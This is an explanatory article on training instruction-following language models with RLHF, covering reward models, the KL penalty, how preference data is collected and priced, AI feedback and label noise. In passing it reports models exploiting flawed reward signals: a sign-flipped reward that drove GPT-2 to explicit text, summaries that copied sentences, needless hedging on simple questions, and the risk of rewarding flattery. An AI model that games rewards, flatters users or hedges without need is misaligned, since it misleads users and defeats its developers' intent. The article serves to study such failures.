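# Training an instruction-following language model from preference data: comparisons, reward models and optimisation methods

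## From predicting text to following instructions

An instruction-following language model answers questions and carries out requests made in ordinary language. Developers start with a model that only continues text, then train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The best-known method for using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, introduced in January 2022, and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

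### What a pretrained model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For any stretch of text, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the step.

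The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the response is the text the model produces in reply. Pretraining does not ensure that the response answers the prompt, because on the web a request can be followed by many kinds of text, including more requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

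Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the result to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well respond with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then one to explain the big bang. This is a reasonable guess about the rest of a document, since a page with one such request may well be a list of them, but it is useless as an answer.

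Ouyang and colleagues show the same behaviour in two other settings. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list did in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem but did not select among the responses, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. A base model can therefore follow instructions, but not reliably.

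Newer and larger base models behave in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

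Both replies contain the correct fact, so OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the further training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out through careful prompting. The amount of computing involved supports this reading. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second). For their largest model, supervised training took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Lambert expects the "unlocking" view to hold mainly for light training of this sort. Frontier developers now use a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning after pretraining, and it is less clear that this training only brings out existing abilities.

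### Why people compare answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The most direct way to teach a model to answer is to fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example responses that developers pay labellers to write. The training procedure is the same as in pretraining, so the model learns to predict each token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens so far. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It achieves a good deal by itself, because it teaches the model to reply to a request instead of continuing it.

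Imitation has limits, however, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies several of them in work on summaries. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model is trained to predict the next token of text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, where an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike anything in the training data.

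Demonstrations also don't directly show how imperfect responses compare with each other. If one response to a medical question is correct but rambling, and another is clear but gets a dose wrong, a labeller's well-written answer doesn't directly show which of the two is better or by how much. Developers need this information because a model in training produces imperfect responses nearly all the time, and improving it means moving it from the worse ones towards the better ones.

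A comparison records that someone judged one response to a prompt better than another, and preference data is a large collection of these comparisons. Judging a response is often easier than writing one, and sometimes people can judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. People would struggle to operate it themselves, but they can recognise when it does what they want. Labellers in that project took three to five seconds on average to choose between two short video clips.

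Developers could instead ask people to score each response out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores in early experiments and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Their tests on artificial tasks, where they knew the true score, indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Comparisons can also be difficult, as the same team describes in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). A person may be sure that one summary is inaccurate and that another misses the main point, but choosing between them means deciding which fault is worse, and two careful people may disagree.

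### The recipe in outline

The recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT has three stages.

1. Labellers write demonstrations for a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune the pretrained model on them.
2. The fine-tuned model produces several responses to each of a larger set of prompts. Labellers rank the responses, and developers train a reward model on the resulting comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that labellers would be likely to choose.
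3. Developers optimise the fine-tuned model so that its responses score well with the reward model. This stage requires no new human judgements.

Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting comparisons on the improved model's responses and training a new reward model on them.

The reward model is a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a score, and train it to agree with the labellers' choices. The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a labeller would choose one over the other. A lead of two points, for instance, means a probability of about 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one player will beat the other.

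A reward model has to stand in for the labellers because training generates more responses than people could read as it runs. In the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues generated two million responses while optimising each model, but had at most about 60,000 human comparisons for any one task.

The third stage takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for them. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. Here an action is a whole response, so the policy is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. During training, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the parameters are adjusted to make responses with good scores more probable and those with bad scores less so. InstructGPT made these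 adjustments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SFT, by contrast, trains the model to match a fixed text one token at a time and gives it no examples of what to avoid.

If developers did nothing else, the policy would drift. The reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores for text unlike those responses may be meaningless. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from which the optimisation started, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. For a prompt x and response y, the quantity to maximise is

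r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

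For example, suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Suppose also that the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and that β is 1.

| Policy's probability of A | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Average reward minus penalty |
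|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give A. With it, the best policy gives A about 73% of the time, and a policy that always gives A does worse than the unchanged reference model. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

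According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. In some of the 2019 experiments, labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

### From simulated robots to general instructions

The method predates its use on language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move, without giving the learning algorithm the true score. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent learned from the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated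 robot a backflip, a task with no obvious formula for scoring it.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls hoping to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018. A prototype from mid-2017, built on an older type of neural network, had not looked promising enough to scale up. The first full version came in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 86% to 88% of the time. The summarisation tasks used 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

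An accident during the same project showed how closely the policy follows whatever score it gets. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. According to OpenAI, labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that kind of text, in natural language. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

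In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models. They collected comparisons in big batches instead of continuously, and kept in close touch with their labellers. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on these comparisons, to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. This is good evidence that training on comparisons improved on imitation alone, at least for one narrow task where the researchers could say fairly exactly what they wanted.

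In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models, which included brainstorming, rewriting and questions about code. Labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 by a wide margin. Most later work on instruction-following models builds on this version of the method.

Developers have since changed every stage of InstructGPT's training process. Demonstrations may come from a stronger model instead of people. According to Lambert, the recipe for Tülu 3 begins with about a million mostly synthetic examples, compared with on the order of ten thousand for InstructGPT. A language model can judge responses in place of human labellers. Some methods use the reward model only to select responses for further supervised fine-tuning, and others train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

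The third stage was optional from the start. Ouyang and colleagues report that the earlier InstructGPT models, to which customers had submitted many of the prompts they used, were trained only on demonstrations. In a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI said that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method from the one in the paper. It later disclosed that text-davinci-002, a 2022 instruct model, was trained with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

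## Collecting preference data from people and from models

Whichever optimisation method developers choose, they first need prompts, responses to them, and judgements of which responses are better. Ouyang and colleagues documented each step for InstructGPT. Later projects have followed the same basic steps but changed who judges the responses, how they record their judgements and how many they make.

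### How OpenAI collected the InstructGPT data

Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 models, so the team first asked labellers to write prompts. Some were tasks the labellers had thought up. Others were few-shot prompts, which give an instruction along with several worked examples. The rest were based on uses that customers had described in their applications to join the waiting list for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software call its models.

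Most prompts in the final datasets came from customers who used the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, to try early InstructGPT models trained on demonstrations. Customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might use what they typed to train further models. The team did not use data from customers' finished products.

They then removed near-duplicate prompts by finding those that shared a long opening, since a customer who tries one template with fifty different inputs would otherwise add fifty near-copies to the data. They kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts so that the models would not learn customers' private details. They also put all of a user's prompts in the same split, so the test prompts came from customers with no prompts in the training data.

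This gave three datasets, with the following numbers of training prompts.

| Dataset | What labellers added | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | Rankings of responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labellers account for a high share of the demonstrations partly because the team turned one few-shot instruction into several training examples, choosing different worked examples each time. Among the customers' prompts for the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. At least 96% of the data was in English.

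The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses, and the researchers checked how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers marked these out of seven. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average mark of six, but made the final choice by judgement.

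For the rankings, a labeller saw one prompt with between four and nine responses. Most came from supervised models, and some from models already trained with PPO. The labeller gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses. Labellers could tie responses of similar quality, and the reward model was not trained on tied pairs.

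A ranking of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. These give less information than the same number of separate judgements, because if a labeller misreads one of nine responses, the mistake can affect all eight comparisons that include that response.

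### What an agreement rate measures

In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, and compare them with the work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, where researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

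Two people who choose between two responses at random will agree half the time, so these rates should be compared with 50% rather than zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means complete agreement.

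*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for two team members who judged the same 50 pairs of responses on each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the requests for help, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 60% of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.21. Two language models judging a larger set of responses to requests for help agreed more often, 84% of the time, but had a lower kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 70% agreement between the models, which happens when both judges favour the same side most of the time.

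Even after this correction, an agreement rate doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently finds it five times out of six. Two labellers will both be right 25 times in 36 and both be wrong once in 36, so they will agree 72% of the time. The rate would be the same if nobody made a mistake but five people in six preferred one response and the sixth preferred the other. The disagreements would then reflect real differences in preference rather than label noise. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because labellers who all like long answers will agree with each other.

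The agreement rate also depends on how close the responses are and on what the labellers have to decide. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately, but 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. One would expect this drop if one response can be more helpful and the other safer, because labellers may weigh the two qualities differently.

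OpenAI collected only one label for most of the InstructGPT comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several labels for each could have helped them find where their contractors disagreed.

### How written instructions shape the data

Labellers' judgements depend on the written instructions they are given. When collecting the InstructGPT training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They write that the evaluation priorities were what they really cared about. They also revised the instructions during the project as they found confusing points and worked out what they wanted to measure.

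Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and this seems to have had an unintended effect. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors, including the ball's size, weight and density, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. The researchers suspect that labellers tended to favour responses that hedged and that the reward model learned to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by collecting the data again without the instruction. The copying in the 2019 summarisation work is a similar case.

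### Later formats and larger collections

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. A crowdworker talked to a model, saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In red-teaming sessions, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the response they did not choose counted as the better one. Workers marked their choice on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not record a tie, but Lambert notes that Anthropic reduced this to a better-or-worse label for training. The public data contain about 122,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

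Anthropic selected its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and conversation, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. It did not filter them by agreement, and later found that its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, a rate it called poor.

Meta collected many more comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat models, 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta added annotators and they got faster with practice. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta used these grades to set how far apart the reward model's scores for the two responses should be. It collected single pairs rather than long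 rankings so that it could cover a wider range of prompts.

Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and each batch used responses from newer models. As the models improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses, so the share of "negligibly better" verdicts rose sharply.

Meta also collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. In 18% of the safety pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. In the last group, the label records only which of two unsafe responses was less bad.

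Labellers can also rate responses one at a time. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the chip company NVIDIA had about 200 annotators in the United States score responses on several attributes, including helpfulness and coherence. The annotators took a training course and a test with 35 sample responses, and each annotation then went through at least two human reviews. The final dataset has 37,120 samples. NVIDIA argued that the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of that number. This argument holds if annotators judge each pair separately, but it applies much less to InstructGPT's method, where a labeller ranks nine responses once and the ranking gives all 36 comparisons. Ratings also bring back the inconsistency that Ziegler and colleagues found with absolute scores.

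NVIDIA later added comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair independently and gave a reason in one or two sentences. NVIDIA removed any sample that an annotator had marked as having no valid response, then kept the three judgements closest to each other. If those three differed by more than two points, it left the sample out of reward-model training. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes questions on which careful people disagree. High agreement among the remaining labels is therefore partly a result of the filtering.

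MultiPref, another public dataset, records disagreement between annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has four judgements, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers, out of a pool of 227 people. The data also include the strength of each preference and the time each person took. Researchers can therefore compare experts with crowdworkers on the same pair, whereas the InstructGPT data rarely allow them to compare any two people this way.

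The largest public source of human judgements is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a free website for comparing language models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes are mainly used for a public leaderboard, but developers can also train on them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) lists a release of 1,799,991 votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, and a later one of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports about 208,000 human reactions in its July 2026 release.

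Public sites attract some unreliable voters. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) worked with 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as adversarial or as coming from bots.

These projects also differ in whether the judge wrote the prompt. InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged responses to customers' requests, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a labeller reading only the prompt may misunderstand what the customer wanted. Arena's voters, Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's annotators judged answers to their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant. But Lambert, crediting the InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, points out that people may prefer answers that agree with them or flatter them, so someone else might be a better judge.

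### What a human comparison costs

Few projects publish what they paid, and the published figures cover different things. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a reward-model team's estimate of its own costs, while Banerjee and colleagues work out a price from another project's total. Lambert, a practitioner, estimates market prices in 2026.

| Source | What the price covers | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
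| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | One pair, judged by a trained annotator | $0.10–0.70 | The team's estimate of its own costs |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One human sample | $1.30–1.55 | At least $60,000 in crowdworker costs, divided by 39,000–45,000 samples |
| Lambert | One human comparison | About $1, sometimes over $10 | Author's estimate for 2026 |
| Lambert | One judgement by a frontier model | Under $0.01 | Author's estimate for 2026 |
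| Banerjee and colleagues | One model-written conversation, two responses and a label | $0.0102 (helpfulness), $0.0194 (summaries) | Measured token counts at commercial rates |

The Skywork team used fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for roughly nine months. That comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 judgements, which would cost between $8,000 and $82,000 at the team's prices.

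Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, this would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early data, because they spend the first weeks settling the instructions. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model.

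Prices for expert labour are harder to establish. NVIDIA hired the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) through Scale AI and says pay depends on the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living, but gives no amount. Lambert reports that vendors' mathematics and coding specialists are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead. His upper figure of over $10 roughly indicates prices at the expensive end of the market, though he doesn't tie it to specialist work.

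### Labels written by a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labels in RLHF with a language model's judgements, which researchers call AI feedback. The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF.

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, to guide a language model that compares responses. They give the model a prompt, two responses labelled A and B, and one or more of the principles, and ask which response fits the principles better. In early versions, they read the answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B". Developers now more often have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. They then add the comparison to the reward model's training data,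 as they would a human one. Anthropic also used the principles to improve demonstrations, by having a model criticise and revise its own responses and then fine-tuning on the final versions.

UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, started from scores instead. GPT-4 scored several models' responses to each prompt on qualities such as truthfulness and how well they followed the instructions. Developers then paired the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

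Banerjee and colleagues chose personas at random from a public collection and had an 8-billion-parameter model write user messages in character, in conversations of up to three turns. The same model produced two responses to the last message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times, and the majority vote decided the label. The order of the responses was shuffled because judges can favour whichever comes first. On average, about 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, as did 88% on a summary pair. After filtering, 105,005 helpfulness conversations and 109,624 summaries remained.

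These figures show that the judge was consistent, not that people would agree with it. To measure agreement with people, Banerjee and colleagues compared a different model, gpt-oss-20b, with two members of their team. On helpfulness, the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. The model therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. But each task had only 50 pairs, so a rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The comparison also tested gpt-oss-20b, which evaluated the finished systems, rather than Qwen-3-32B, which wrote the training labels.

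Some preference pairs need no judge. Developers can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Lambert gives another example, in which a model writes two poems about a goldfish, one with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and one without it. The first poem is the better response to the full instruction because only that poem was written with the full instruction.

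### What the price difference buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model-written data bought with the same budget to find out whether cheaper labels make better models. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, which trains on comparisons without a reward model. The data budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000, with an additional $13,000 tier for human data. gpt-oss-20b then compared the models' answers with reference answers.

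Model-written data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and more data added little. The same amount paid for between 76 and 769 human samples, and the models trained on them barely changed on helpfulness. At $13,000, or 10,000 samples, human data overtook the best model-written result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after 230 human samples, and it needed about 6,000 to recover.

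The result depends on the price of a human label. Banerjee and colleagues assumed $1.30 per label, which makes human data about 130 times as expensive as model-written data for helpfulness. At Skywork's lowest figure of $0.10, it would be about 10 times as expensive. The choice of judge also matters, because models trained on one language model's preferences may be rated highly by another for reasons that people don't share. The small agreement check reduces this concern but can't rule it out.

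In the same experiment, mixing the two kinds of data in one training run usually did worse than using the better kind alone. Driss and colleagues got a different result when they weighted the examples. They took 155,577 votes from Arena users and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. They then estimated how much each example helped the reward model on a small, carefully chosen dataset, and gave the helpful examples more weight. A weighted mixture of human and model labels did better than either source alone, and better than all the data with equal weights.

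The two findings are compatible. Banerjee and colleagues added the datasets together, so examples that taught the model something harmful had as much influence as any others. Driss and colleagues could reduce the influence of those examples, but they needed a trustworthy set to measure against. One of their sets held 3,000 selected expert preferences from Arena, and another used labels from qualified people or from checks against known answers. Even when a model writes most of the labels, this approach still needs a smaller set of reliable ones.

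### Biases in model-written labels

Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and model-written data as less noisy but more biased. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but a judge's consistent preference does not. If a judge always slightly favours confident answers, a model trained on a million of its labels will learn that preference more reliably than one trained on a thousand. Similarly, asking for 32 votes on each pair makes the verdict more stable but can't correct a bias that all the votes share.

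Researchers have found that language models rate their own responses above those of other models, which Lambert calls self-preference bias. A developer who uses one model both to write and to judge responses may therefore reward that model's habits. Some teams have trained separate judging models to avoid this, but Lambert notes that few documented training recipes use them, and he thinks the leading general models are usually good enough for judging.

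Other biases affect preference data whether the judge is a person or a model. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, particular formatting and answers that agree with the user. Developers can detect and reduce the first two fairly easily. Excessive agreement is harder to address, because it reflects a human weakness that labelling instructions often don't mention.

### How much of the data models write

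Models produce a large part of the preference data in published recipes. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) breaks down RLHFlow, a popular mixture of 796,391 pairs. GPT-4 labelled about 45% of the pairs, which come from three sources, including UltraFeedback. About 34% comes from human judgements by paid labellers or Reddit users. The remaining 20% comes from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks.

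People verified fewer than 500,000 of the Skywork team's preference pairs, and an automatic process selected the remaining tens of millions. Human verification covered only a couple of percent of the final pool, but the team credits it with most of the improvement in its reward models. Some of the unverified pairs may still carry their original human labels, so this percentage doesn't show how many labels a model wrote.

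Both recipes are public, and leading companies may use different methods. Lambert reports that many in the industry see human data as a major technical advantage, and that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. NVIDIA has combined human comparisons from Scale AI with model judgements for its Nemotron models. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data later, perhaps by having people judge the difficult cases and a model judge the rest.

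### Whose preferences the data record

Ouyang and colleagues say that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of particular groups of people, not on human preferences in general. Labellers influenced the model most directly. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had drawn those customers from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

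*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies this arrangement as "extension", in which labellers apply the researchers' own judgement to more cases. The screening test fits that description because the researchers chose people who agreed with them. Under extension, a labeller who disagrees with the researchers has made a mistake, but if labellers are meant to represent the public, the disagreement may be what the developer needs to know. The held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few individuals. However, the held-out labellers came from the same suppliers, so their preferences are weak evidence about anyone else's.

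Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether some labels record a preference. They argue from decades of behavioural research that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that small changes in context can alter the answer. This is especially common for the value judgements that matter most in deciding how a model should behave. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are closer to what people want, since removing annotators also removes their views.

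With AI feedback, the preferences come from the people who write the judge's principles and from whatever the judging model learned in its own training. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback adopts GPT-4's judgements without collecting any new ones from people. Principles are at least easier to inspect than the labelling habits of 40 contractors, and more people can help to write them. Anthropic has experimented with having groups outside the company write principles and then training models on them.

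## Errors in preference data and the cost of cleaning them

A mistaken preference label can look the same as a carefully considered one. Suppose someone asks a model for comments on a poem. One response lists three faults, and the other praises the poem and mentions a single fault in passing. The dataset records that the labeller preferred the second response. The labeller may have clicked on the wrong response, picked the friendlier one without reading the poem, or read everything carefully and decided that gentle criticism helps a writer more.

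The remedy for an unreliable preference label depends on its cause. Mistakes, such as misreadings or slips of the hand, vary between labellers, so a second or third opinion tends to expose them. Labellers often share shortcuts, which are quick rules used in place of the judgement the developer wanted, so more opinions from the same people will only repeat them. When careful people disagree, nobody has made an error, and the developer must either choose whose view the model should follow or record the split. Mistakes and shortcuts count as label noise, but disagreement counts only if the project has a standard that settles the question.

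### How a shortcut reached a finished model

In the 2019 summarisation work, labellers picked the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. GPT-2 was trained on their choices and learned to copy from the source. OpenAI measured how many summary sentences did not appear in the source. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset for accuracy.

| Who or what wrote the summary | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit |
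|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-2 trained on comparisons | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 | 26 |
| GPT-2 after both kinds of training | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 | 11 |
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | – | – |

Training on comparisons made the summaries much more accurate, mostly by replacing original sentences with copied ones. The instructions partly explain the copying, because they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and copying is an easy way to be accurate. But they don't explain why labellers strongly preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person. The researchers disagreed with the labellers and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

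OpenAI's explanation is that labellers wanted to work fast and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". A labeller can spot a copied sentence in seconds but has to read the source closely to check a paraphrase. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues say only that some labellers may have done this.

The labels also taught the model to skip uninformative preamble, such as greetings, and start with the substance. The model copied the opening of the text in 77.6% of its news summaries, but in only 1.4% when the article began with such preamble. On Reddit posts the figures were 28.3% and 0.2%. Discarding all the labels would therefore have removed useful information along with the shortcut.

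A shortcut like this can go unnoticed in the usual measurements, because labellers who share a rule agree with each other and prefer the model that has learned it. Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluating a model with the same people who trained it shows that the model fits their judgements, but not that their judgements capture what the researchers care about. Comparing the labellers' choices with the researchers' own is more revealing. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on Reddit summaries. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

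The team fed the labels into training while it was still running, so the labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check for such problems. OpenAI says the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had finished.

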